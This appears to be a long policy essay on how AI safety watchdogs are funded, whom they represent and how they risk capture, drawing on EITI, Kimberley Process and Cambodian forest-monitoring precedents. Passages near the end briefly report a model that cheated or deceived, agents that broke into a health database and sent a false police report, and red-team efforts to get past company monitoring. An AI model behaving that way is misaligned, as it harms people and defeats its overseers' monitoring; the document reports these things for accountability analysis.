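Public money can pay for real opposition, even though a government that funds a watchdog may want to protect its own industry or reputation. In Australia, the automated Robodebt scheme raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. According to ICAAD, a legal challenge by Victoria Legal Aid, which depends on government funding, forced the state to obtain the advice that confirmed the scheme was unlawful. The bigger weakness is that a new government can end the funding, as happened with the EITI's funding from USAID.

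A levy would make the whole industry pay without letting any one company choose who scrutinises it. Just Security proposes a fund modelled on the schemes through which telecoms companies help pay for wider internet access. Even a levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have raised $33 million, almost as much as Redwood's grant. But the levy would have to be compulsory. The EITI relies on voluntary contributions from companies, and at the end of 2023 three companies had not paid their invoices. The fund would also need trustees who were not appointed by the industry.

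The best evidence is for fees assigned by a regulator, though it comes from another industry. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and they could choose and pay the auditors themselves. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

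The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payments and how much from the repeat inspections. A regulator would also find it harder to catch an AI evaluator who understated a risk than someone who misreported a chimney reading, because an inspector can measure the chimney again.

### How to tell whether money biases findings

Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI evaluators, and a list of donors can show only a motive for bias. A direct test would give several evaluators the same confidential evidence and randomly assign each to be paid by either the developer or a central fund. If those paid by the developer consistently judged the risk to be lower, the source of payment would be the likely cause. Planting faults, as in the comparison of inside and outside teams, would help show which evaluators were mistaken.

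Bias in the choice of subject would be harder to find, because a study that nobody funds leaves no report to examine. Coefficient could let independent researchers read its rejected applications in confidence. They could hide which company each project planned to examine, ask outside experts to score the proposals, and check whether projects about Anthropic got less money than equally good ones about OpenAI.

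Researchers could also use Anthropic's share offering to test whether donations influence watchdogs. Some nonprofits will accept donations from its newly rich employees, while METR and others will refuse. Researchers could compare what both groups publish about Anthropic before and after the money arrives, using their work on OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a baseline. Organisations that accept the money may have been friendlier to Anthropic all along, so the change within each group would be more informative than the gap between them.

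## Who speaks for the public, and what it costs them

Donors can keep a watchdog running without giving it the right to speak for the public. The EITI tried to address this by reserving seats for civil society on every national committee and setting rules for how governments must treat the people who hold them. Frontier AI has no comparable arrangement, and most of its watchdogs are self-appointed.

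### How civil society fills its seats

The government, the companies and civil society each choose their own members of an EITI committee, and the civil society members must be independent of the other two. In Uganda, which joined in 2020, campaign groups organised themselves and nominated their members during the sign-up process, according to EITI's *Civil society engagement*.

Other countries did worse. *Critical Reflections on 15 Years of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)*, an overview of research on the scheme, notes that government officials in Mongolia picked the first civil society members, though the country later reversed this. In Chad, the process was so complex and centralised that only transparency experts and educated people took part. The researchers who studied Chad warned that civil society groups do not always represent communities.

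Letting civil society groups nominate their own representatives stops a minister from choosing tame critics. But those groups may all be specialists based in the capital, and people who live beside a mine may never have heard of them.

The EITI also has rules about what happens to these people once they start asking questions. Under EITI's *Protocol* on civil society participation, the board and its validators consider whether civil society representatives can:

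- speak in public about the EITI without restraint, coercion or reprisal;
- operate freely, without obstruction from rules on registration or funding;
- communicate and cooperate with each other, including with groups outside the committee;
- take a full part in designing, running and evaluating the process;
- speak freely about natural resources and use the EITI to promote public debate.

The protection covers committee members and anyone else in civil society who is substantively involved. Validators also look for self-censorship, because fear may keep critics quiet even if the government arrests no one. If a problem arises, the board's Rapid Response Committee can investigate, and the board can respond with anything from a letter to expulsion.

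However, the board looks for a "direct link" between the mistreatment and the EITI. Suppose a campaigner questions a mining licence and police arrest her a month later for tax evasion. The government will say the arrest has nothing to do with mining, and the board may struggle to prove otherwise. This gives governments that want to silence a critic a reason to choose an unrelated charge.

### Azerbaijan leaves

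Azerbaijan published the first national report under the EITI in 2005 and in 2009 became the first country to comply with the initiative's rules. It then passed laws that made it very hard for independent groups to operate. In April 2015 it became the first country to lose its compliant status, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute, a nonprofit that works on oil, gas and mining.

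The laws worked mainly through paperwork. EITI's *Azerbaijan* (2017), a paper its secretariat wrote for the board, describes the requirements. At least every two years, an NGO needed a document from the Ministry of Justice confirming its registration, and without it the NGO could not open a bank account or sign a grant agreement. One campaigner applied seven times in 2014, and the ministry refused every time. Foreign donors needed official approval for each grant, and the NGO then had to register it separately. One donor had to cancel more than €6 million of grants. Another campaigner said the ministry refused a grant in 2014 and accepted it in 2016, though the wording of the agreement had not changed.

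In October 2016 the EITI board told Azerbaijan's government to abolish three of these requirements before the next board meeting. The government shortened some deadlines and asked for fewer documents, but kept all three. The board suspended Azerbaijan on 9 March 2017, and the government withdrew the next day. The government's *Statement on future of EITI in Azerbaijan* (2017) called the suspension unfair, accused the EITI of straying from transparency in the extractive industries, and promised to continue publishing the government's revenues.

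This was a serious objection, since Azerbaijan had produced twenty reports. In an interview carried by the Azerbaijani news agency Turan, Dyveke Rogan, a policy director at the EITI, answered that NGOs needed these protections to ask the questions that would hold the government and companies to account.

The board had used one of its strongest sanctions to defend critics in Azerbaijan, even though the country was still submitting its reports. But the sanction did little harm because, as *Azerbaijan's Lost Transparency* (de Waal, 2017) explains, the government had nearly finished raising international money for most of its new gas pipelines to Europe. The United States had also just repealed its own disclosure rule. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development had called EITI membership a "bellwether" in 2016, but in October 2017 it approved a $500 million loan for one of the pipelines.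 Human Rights Watch's *Azerbaijan Gets US$500 Million Loan for Gas Transportation* (2017) criticised the bank for giving up its leverage while Ilgar Mammadov, an activist who had promoted revenue transparency, was still in prison.

The local activists lost the most. Gubad Ibadoghlu, an economist who had pressed the government for years to keep its EITI commitments, told de Waal that the government had dealt with the problem "by totally avoiding it". The authorities arrested him in July 2023. They held him for 274 days and then moved him to house arrest, according to Amnesty International (2026), which lists him among academics targeted for dissent. Nobody knows whether he would have stayed free if Azerbaijan had remained in the EITI. But once it had left, the EITI could no longer suspend its membership, and the EITI's chair could do little more than write to the president.

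### Ethiopia gets in

The board was less firm with Ethiopia. A 2009 law there barred most groups from working on human rights if they received more than a tenth of their money from abroad. In 2010 the board put off Ethiopia's application until the law was "no longer in place". Human Rights Watch (2013) called this the first time the EITI had rebuffed a candidate expressly on human rights grounds. In March 2014 the board admitted Ethiopia without special conditions, although the law was still in force. Human Rights Watch (2014) called the decision an affront to Ethiopian activists in prison or exile.

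In *Open Letter on Ethiopia*, Clare Short, the former British minister who then chaired the EITI, had argued for admitting Ethiopia. She thought a candidate needed only enough space for civil society to work with the EITI, which was "not a human rights standard", and that a rejection would leave local activists with nowhere to go. She also wrote that civil society inside Ethiopia clearly supported the application, and that the board should listen to it instead of to exiles.

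That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a group that the government can close may not feel free to oppose the government's application. Exiles can speak freely, but they won't live with the consequences. The board had to decide whom to believe when the people best placed to know were the least able to speak openly.

EITI membership doesn't usually make critics freer, either. One study in the overview found that civil rights did not improve in Azerbaijan or Kazakhstan after they joined. The civil society members of the EITI's board acknowledged this general pattern in Natural Resource Governance Institute's *EITI Should Do Better to Protect Civic Space*, written before the scheme's 2026 conference. Ethiopia replaced its law in 2019, but under a new prime minister who introduced many other reforms.

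The same board members complained that the EITI often fails to use its powers, through ignorance or lack of political will. They cited the Philippines in 2022, where the national process broke down and the board ignored its own civil society members. They could not join an EITI delegation that visited Guyana over similar concerns in January 2026. The rules currently expect every national committee to monitor how the government treats civil society, and the board members want to make this a duty.

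### Did Nigeria's NGOs stand in for the public?

Osuoka (2020), in *Cooptation and contention*, raises a more basic objection that would apply even if every government behaved perfectly. The EITI assumed that NGOs would take the published figures to the public, who would then demand better government. Osuoka argues that in Nigeria the NGOs didn't effectively use the audits to mobilise people. The scheme treated a few professional NGOs as if they were the whole of civil society, and this turned a political struggle over oil into a technical exercise. It also allowed the World Bank to cite the scheme when other groups asked for bigger changes to protect people's rights and livelihoods.

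Osuoka contrasts the audits with the strikes and protests that shut down much of Nigeria in January 2012, after the government ended a fuel subsidy and the price of petrol more than doubled overnight. According to Osuoka, such mass movements forced out more significant information about public money than the Nigerian EITI had. That April, a parliamentary inquiry reported that fraud and mismanagement in the subsidy scheme had cost about $6.8 billion.

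The overview of EITI research partly answers this. It describes the publication of payments as an "entry point", a subject on which governments, companies and campaigners can start to build trust before moving on to harder ones. Some countries later published contracts, licences and the names of owners. Protest is also limited as a way of checking accounts. Nigerians protested because the price of petrol suddenly doubled. An underpaid royalty won't bring people onto the streets, so someone has to keep reading the audits after the protests end.

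But the reply doesn't answer Osuoka's complaint about representation. Reading the accounts lets an NGO tell people whether they add up, but it doesn't give the NGO the authority to agree to an oil project on behalf of the people who live nearby.

### Whom AI watchdogs represent

METR and Apollo Research claim expertise and have never claimed to represent anyone. Expertise is enough for much of their work, since experts don't need a public mandate to warn that something is unsafe. But although METR judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models to be low, the people who would bear that risk should decide whether it is acceptable, and in return for what.

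Other groups that speak for the public have long disagreed about what it should fear. Some concentrate on catastrophic risks, and others on harms already happening, including discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter focused on imaginary dangers and left out real ones, such as the exploitation of workers and the taking of people's data.

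The events of 2026 narrowed this gap. The plaintiffs in November's lawsuit against five developers include Irreplaceable Education Fund; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about the dangers of advanced systems. In their complaint, the plaintiffs list AI agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Campaigners worried about loss of control and those worried about medical privacy can both object to the database intrusion.

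The groups still have unequal funding. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute, who works on AI policy in India, told the global civil society alliance CIVICUS that plenty of funders will pay for AI safety institutes and "guardrails", but that a researcher who suggests the police or the welfare system may not need AI at all will find "no money for that research". This is one person's experience, but it fits with the fact that a small number of donors fund most AI safety work.

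CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* also surveyed civil society organisations. Only 17% of respondents said they tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated, while about a third said they would like to. They lacked money and technical staff, and some feared that their governments would punish them. Groups from poorer countries also cited the cost of travelling to international meetings, the difficulty of getting visas, and discussions held only in English. Remote participation does not help much in South Sudan, where one respondent said poor internet connections kept local groups out.

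Campaigners sometimes overcome these obstacles. In Brazil, they successfully opposed an early AI bill that the industry favoured, though companies have since increased their lobbying against its stricter replacement. Brazilian campaigners could lobby their legislature, but they have no comparable way to influence a safety framework that OpenAI or Anthropic writes in San Francisco, even though it governs models that Brazilians use.

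Workers know things that neither type of watchdog can easily find out. In May 2023 more than 150 people in Nairobi who had moderated content or labelled data for services including Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union. Some had spent their working days reading descriptions of sexual abuse so that a model could learn to avoid such content. Testing the finished model would not show how this work affected them. Yet the terms for embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic concern the companies' own staff and systems, and data workers have no say in what gets examined.

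### A promised seat in Brussels

The European Union's AI Act provides for an advisory forum of industry, small businesses, academics and civil society to advise the officials who apply the law. Civil society groups can apply for seats, but the European Commission appoints the members, whereas in the EITI these groups choose their own representatives.

Applications to join the forum closed in September 2025. By April 2026 the Commission had not announced who had been selected or when the forum would meet. That month, thirty organisations and five individuals complained to the head of the Commission's AI Office in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, saying that several requests for information had received no adequate answer.

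The delay mattered because officials were already deciding how to apply the law, including its bans on certain uses of AI, and the EU was considering changes to the law on which the forum could have advised. Without the forum, influence went to groups with contacts and an office near the Commission. Small organisations also have to find money and staff before they can take part, which is hard without a start date.

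The signatories included a disability forum, an anti-racism network, a consumer organisation and a public service union. Together they represent many of the people AI watchdogs tend to leave out. None of the thirty organisations is known mainly for work on catastrophic risk, although that may only reflect whom the organisers asked.

Setting up the forum on time might not have changed much, since it can only advise. But the EITI's experience suggests that a seat is useful mainly because someone has to notice when it is unfilled. The signatories could complain about the forum's delay because the law had provided for one.

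### Subpoenas for OpenAI's critics

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode had three full-time employees at the time (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project and Tyler Johnston, a member of the group, who received his subpoena at home in Oklahoma. That year, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation.

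OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its litigation with Elon Musk. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He added that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit.

OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, a competitor who was trying to stop its restructuring, but it asked for much more than that. Calvin said that OpenAI demanded his private communications about SB 53, a bill it was then lobbying to weaken. Johnston said the company had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public with whom the Midas Project had discussed the restructuring. OpenAI did not need those names to ask about Musk's money, and a former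 employee who had spoken in confidence would have good reason to fear being identified.

Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and that it would not hand over any documents. By October 2025, OpenAI had not responded. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that saying so might put his career at risk.

OpenAI apparently got nothing from Encode, but Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston said insurers then refused to cover the Midas Project. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford to send such demands, while an organisation with three employees has to stop other work to deal with one.

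### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Watchdogs also depend on people inside the companies, who have more to lose. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had not fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It did not describe the violations in its public statement. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term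 interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had followed the working norms of the time and had not leaked to the press. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. They worried most about their former colleagues, who would not know what was allowed if conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company answered with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

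Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and a researcher may sincerely believe that he shared only what he was supposed to. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend on which account is true. Five weeks later OpenAI signed its agreements with outside assessors, and an engineer deciding whether to be candid with an assessor would surely remember what happened to METR's contact.

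### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway.

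These are useful protections, but they have gaps:

- They apply only to employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who stumbles on a problem doesn't qualify, and neither does a contractor.
- They don't cover disclosures to journalists, nonprofits or outside evaluators such as METR.
- A danger that falls short of SB 53's definition of catastrophe qualifies only if the company has also broken the law.

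Other Californian law fills part of the first gap, because it protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people, covering contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to violations of the AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. But it covers only breaches of the law, not risky practices that the AI Act permits. Most frontier developers also do their main research in the United States, where an employee could not safely assume that a European court would help.

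Neither law fits what Korbak describes. As a safety researcher, he was probably a covered employee under SB 53, but METR is not on the law's list of recipients, and a private conversation with METR is unlikely to count as public disclosure in Europe. Whistleblower laws protect the exceptional act of reporting an employer, but embedded evaluators rely on ordinary conversations that aren't reports, and employees who fear for their jobs can say less.

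### How to detect silence

The nonprofits that talked about their subpoenas have kept speaking out. The Midas Project twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in the following year, and Calvin publicly supported the first complaint. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also received a subpoena, and its founder, Tyler Whitmer, is now one of the lawyers suing OpenAI and four other developers.

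But these are the people who chose to fight. A small charity that dropped a project about OpenAI after reading about Calvin's dinner would have no reason to announce it. To look for such cases, researchers could anonymously survey nonprofits that work on AI, including those that never received a subpoena, and ask whether they had abandoned work on a particular company and why. They could also compare how often the recipients and similar groups wrote about OpenAI before and after August 2025, using their work on Google and Anthropic as a baseline. The survey would probably be more informative than this comparison, because only about seven groups are known to have received subpoenas.

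Evaluators such as METR and Apollo could record how many company employees they asked to speak to, how many agreed, and how many approached them unprompted. If far fewer staff came forward at OpenAI than at Anthropic, fear could be the reason, but so could OpenAI's rules on approved contacts. An anonymous questionnaire in which employees reported whether they had kept a safety concern from an evaluator, and what they thought would happen if they raised it, could help separate the two explanations.

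From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports made under SB 53. A low number could mean that the companies are careful or that their employees are afraid to report, so it will be hard to interpret alone. If the questionnaire found many employees with serious concerns in a year when almost nobody had contacted the attorney general, fear would be the likelier explanation.

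## Capture: when taking part protects the industry

A watchdog can also go quiet without anyone threatening it. Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. It doesn't require bribery or bad faith, and it can start in at least three ways.

When a respected campaign group takes part in an industry scheme, customers and officials tend to assume that the scheme works, and companies benefit from that assumption even if they ignore everything the group says. A monitor also has a reason to soften a harsh report if it expects the company or government under scrutiny to withdraw its access in response. And people who share friends, offices and career prospects with those they watch may gradually adopt their view of problems.

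These dangers need different remedies. A group can resign its seat, and a contract or a law can protect access, but neither remedy would stop an evaluator from liking the engineers they work with or hoping to join them.

### How the Kimberley Process certifies diamonds

Campaigners helped build the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme for diamonds. Global Witness first exposed the trade in blood diamonds in 1998 and became an official observer when the scheme began (Global Witness 2011). According to IMPACT's *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds* (2017), the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on blood diamonds in December 2000, and months of talks between governments, campaigners and the industry produced the scheme, which started on 1 January 2003.

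An exporting country checks where a parcel of rough diamonds came from, seals it in a tamper-resistant container and issues a certificate. Customs officers in the importing country inspect the certificate before they let the parcel in. Participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme, so a country that loses its membership loses most of its legal buyers. By 2011 more than 75 countries took part.

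Two rules limit what the scheme can do. It defines conflict diamonds as those that rebels or their allies use to pay for fighting against a legitimate government. If a government's own soldiers kill miners and take over a diamond field, the stones still count as conflict-free. Governments also decide by consensus, so a few of them can block a suspension or a change to the definition. Observers, such as campaigners and the industry's World Diamond Council, cannot vote, though the council said it does have a voice, IDEX Online reported.

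### The Marange diamond fields

In 2008 the Zimbabwean army seized the Marange diamond fields and killed around 200 miners, according to Global Witness. A team from the Kimberley Process visited in 2009 and recommended suspending Zimbabwe. The other member governments instead agreed a plan for a monitor to approve exports. In June 2010 Zimbabwean police arrested Farai Maguwu, a local researcher who had recently met that monitor to discuss the abuses, and held him for more than a month.

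Campaigners walked out of a Kimberley Process meeting in Kinshasa in June 2011 because, Global Witness said, the scheme would not deal with human rights abuses in the diamond trade. Later that year the scheme authorised exports from two companies at Marange. Campbell's *Global Witness Leaves Kimberley Process* describes that decision as the immediate reason Global Witness resigned from the scheme on 5 December.

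Charmian Gooch, one of Global Witness's founders, told reporters that, besides Marange, the Kimberley Process had failed to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and blatant breaches of its rules, according to Mail & Guardian's *Kimberley Process left in the lurch over diamond dispute* (2011). She said most consumers still could not tell where their diamonds came from.

Global Witness had no vote, so it could not stop the Marange exports from inside the scheme. But jewellers could reassure customers by pointing out that the group which exposed blood diamonds belonged to the scheme that certified their stones. After Global Witness resigned publicly and gave its reasons, jewellers could no longer say this.

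### Why other groups stayed

The World Diamond Council's president, Eli Izhakoff, accepted that the scheme was imperfect but warned that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged", according to Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme*. The council had an interest in keeping its critics in the scheme, but some of those critics agreed with it.

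Fair Jewelry Action's *Some Thoughts On Global Witness, The Kimberley Process And All That* calls Global Witness's critique "99% accurate" but still argues for staying in the Kimberley Process. It describes the scheme as ineffective but not outdated, with powers that governments could choose to use. There was some evidence for this, since the scheme had removed the Republic of Congo in 2004, when the country was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for. The paper also cites the $2.4 billion annual budget for UN peacekeeping in Côte d'Ivoire, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as a reminder of the conflicts that uncontrolled diamonds had helped to cause.

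The campaigners who stayed in the Kimberley Process worked through a coalition. *Kimberley Process Not Effective for Responsible Diamond Governance* (Kabba, 2017) credits the coalition with bringing violations to the scheme's attention and recommending improvements to the supply chain. Groups from diamond-producing countries also had more to lose by leaving than Global Witness, which could criticise the scheme from London and expect newspapers to report it. A small organisation in Sierra Leone that left might never again get to question its own mining officials in front of foreign governments.

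IMPACT, a Canadian group that had helped found the scheme, stayed for six more years, pressing for a wider definition of conflict diamonds and better tracing of stones. At a meeting in Brisbane in December 2017, governments discussed the definition again but did not agree to widen it, and IMPACT resigned. According to IMPACT, its director, Joanne Lebert, told the members that "consumers are being sold something that is not real". Sanderson (2018), in *‘Blood diamond’ agreement fails consumers, says NGO*, noted that only one international NGO remained.

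IPIS, a Belgian research institute in the coalition, shared many of IMPACT's criticisms but kept calling for reform from inside. Neither leaving nor staying persuaded governments to change the definition in those six years, largely because of the consensus rule. Critics mainly controlled whether the scheme could use their names, while any government that profits from the current definition can block a new one whether or not they take part.

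### Cambodia's forest monitor

Global Witness had already held a more powerful position in Cambodia. Logging there was lucrative and often illegal. According to ODI, a British development research institute, Cambodia exported an estimated $2.5 billion of timber through official and unofficial channels between 1991 and 1998.

In 1999 foreign donors meeting in Tokyo asked for an independent monitor of the Cambodian government's promised forestry reforms, and the government appointed Global Witness. The donors had leverage because the International Monetary Fund's return to Cambodia and a new World Bank loan both depended on the deal. Patrick Alley of Global Witness called it a great day and said the group would have full access to the government's timber records.

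Global Witness's job was to audit those records and judge whether the forestry department and the environment ministry's inspectors were doing their jobs. Its role is the closest precedent for an embedded evaluator at an AI company, since it worked inside the system it monitored and needed that system's permission to stay.

Global Witness still contradicted the government after it gained access. The government had claimed since 1999 that it had eliminated illegal logging. In a report published while it was the official monitor, Global Witness acknowledged that the prime minister's crackdown had at first made a big difference, but said that illegal logging continued throughout the country.

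After the government threatened to expel Global Witness, the two sides signed a protocol on publication. The Cambodia Daily's *Gov’t, NGO Sign New Forestry Pact* explains that Global Witness could release reports on individual crimes after consulting the government and giving it adequate time to respond. It had more freedom to publish if it suspected a cover-up. These terms slowed Global Witness down but did not let the government delete its findings.

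#### The removal

The protocol lasted only as long as the government wanted it to. In December 2002 Global Witness accused the police of violence against villagers who had come to the forestry department with concerns about logging plans. The government denied the accusation. In January it gave the group three months' notice, and in April 2003 it ended the appointment. A spokesman told AFP that Global Witness's term had been due to expire that month anyway (*Cambodian government says environment group "broke promises"*, 2003).

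Donors had written conditions for this situation. Global Witness pointed out in *Cambodian Government Terminates Independent Forest Monitoring* that Cambodia was in breach of the terms for receiving more of a $30 million World Bank loan. The United States publicly deplored Cambodia's decision to end the group's monitoring and warned that independent monitoring would affect its future aid, according to the U.S. State Department's *Cambodia's Termination of Forest Monitoring by Global Witness* (2003).

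The government appointed SGS, a commercial inspection company, instead of taking Global Witness back, a choice Global Witness strongly criticised. The Phnom Penh Post's *Conflict over forests getting worse, says USAID* reports that donors then refused to pay for the new monitor, so the government paid with loan money. The donors probably meant to punish the government, but their refusal made the monitor financially dependent on the government it was inspecting.

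When the SGS contract ended in December 2005, monitoring stalled. Other NGOs were reluctant to take on a role that had become so controversial, according to the Phnom Penh Post's *Who's watching the forests?*. In the same article, the deputy head of the forestry authority dismissed a Global Witness report as "nothing more than an annoying sound". Global Witness kept investigating from outside, and the government later barred several of its staff from the country.

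Global Witness was not captured in Cambodia, and it probably lost the job because it refused to go along with the government. But the government regained control over who held the job. Inside access had limits even before that, since some of the group's reports did not lead to effective prosecutions, according to The Cambodia Daily's *UN Review Leaves Forest Crimes Unreported*.

An AI company could do something similar without breaking its word. Anthropic and other developers have promised the White House they will work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but did not promise to keep any particular one. If METR became too troublesome, Anthropic could replace it with a more agreeable organisation. Anthropic already has other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, which is also a commercial partner.

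### What MSI Integrity found in forty schemes

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) looks for wider patterns in multi-stakeholder initiatives, the schemes that companies and civil society run together. It draws on a decade of research into 40 of them. All 40 have a governing body with members from different groups, an international standard that affects human rights, and some way of checking that members comply. The researchers examined how the schemes made decisions, what their standards covered, how they looked for violations and handled complaints, and whether they had improved people's lives.

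MSI Integrity concluded that "this grand experiment has failed". In its view, the schemes did not hold companies to account, protect people from abuse or help victims get redress. Few gave governing-body seats to the people the companies affected. The researchers also warned that taking part could discourage civil society groups from confronting companies. A group that has to reach agreement with a company every few months may find it awkward to campaign against that company in between.

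*Rethinking MSIs*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quotes a passage from the report in which MSI Integrity accepts that the schemes can be important places for learning, dialogue and building trust. MSI Integrity objects to governments and customers treating the schemes as protection.

MSI Integrity invited replies and published them in a series with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. One contributor argued that it was too soon to abandon these schemes, pointing out that the pandemic had just exposed fatal weaknesses in national and global governance. If governments are failing too, closing the schemes won't necessarily lead to something stronger.

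The study's evidence supports its criticism of how the schemes work better than it supports its broadest conclusion. A researcher can see from a scheme's rules that victims have nowhere to complain. Showing that the scheme achieved nothing also requires knowing how its members would have behaved without it, and few of the 40 schemes had produced evidence good enough to show whether they had made a difference.

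### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

Civil society groups have already tried a shared scheme in AI. Several large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and later brought in nonprofits and academics to discuss good practice. When the digital rights group Access Now joined, it said that ethical principles could only be a first step and that AI also needed binding safeguards.

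Access Now resigned from the partnership about a year later, in October 2020. In its letter to the partnership's leaders, it said it had valued meeting other members but had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It added that the partnership had not influenced or changed the attitude of member companies. Green, a researcher who studies technology and government, praised Access Now for recognising the power in resigning.

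The partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied that it worked closely with technology companies to change their behaviour. That may be true, but Access Now had seen no results after a year as a member. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* also reports that the partnership published its members' names but rarely revealed which of them had contributed to its policy papers. A reader could therefore assume that Access Now agreed with a paper it had not helped to write. As with diamonds, a member that disagreed could correct this impression only by saying so in public or leaving.

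### What METR has to negotiate

METR depends on companies for access, though it doesn't sit on their committees or take their money. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, and plans to spend some of the money on evaluating companies' monitoring systems and investigating incidents. It can't do much of that work unless the companies give it access.

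METR acknowledged in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report that its working relationships with the companies had influenced the process. Companies could withdraw silently, and the report left out some unflattering claims. The option to withdraw silently may have helped persuade four competitors to take part in something new, but it also means readers can't rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing its results.

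Anthropic had even more control over METR's March review of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication. METR wrote that it hoped to limit such powers to redactions in future, and Anthropic has no veto under the access it announced in October.

#### Criticism under a veto

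Anthropic did not use the veto, although METR's review included findings that were unflattering to the company. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 surveyed staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had originally said this was likely or already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

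METR also recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% to something closer to 100%. It listed cases in which the model had cheated or deceived, and said Anthropic's tests might have missed other, similarly serious misbehaviour.

METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review after Anthropic saw the first version and revised its own report. METR published a list of the issues it had removed, and an evaluator should drop a criticism when the company fixes the problem, so the removals alone don't show that Anthropic persuaded METR to soften its review.

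Two other cases are harder to judge. In both, METR dropped minor objections to Anthropic's reasoning because of things the company had told it privately. One objection concerned why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. METR wrote that Anthropic had explained the cause, but did not say what it was. Readers can't tell whether good evidence or friendly persuasion changed METR's mind, so it helps that METR labelled these cases.

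#### Access after criticism

METR has not lost its access by criticizing Anthropic so far. Two weeks after the March review, METR published the results of a three-week attempt to get past some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. In May it wrote that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and gave METR far deeper access the following month.

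OpenAI has behaved similarly. METR's president, Chris Painter, sent the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face incident on 30 September. Three weeks later, METR published the weaknesses that it and Redwood Research had found in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI then signed a new agreement with METR in November. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, METR's contact at the company, is evidence to the contrary, although the two sides dispute the reason for it.

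Cambodia's government removed a monitor that kept contradicting its central claim. METR has not yet contradicted Anthropic's central claim. It has criticized the company's evidence but agreed each time that the risk was low. Anthropic can tolerate a reviewer who thinks its arguments are weak, but a finding that its latest model was too dangerous to release could cost it billions of dollars.

### Friends, offices and jobs

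Gyges thinks METR was never independent, and so does not think it has been captured. METR's staff have social ties to AI company employees, and METR has disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff.

Gyges has a fair point about appearances, and METR partly accepts it by disclosing its conflicts of interest. But readers can learn from a disclosure only that a friendship exists, not whether the evaluator trusted a friend's explanation more than they would have trusted a stranger's.

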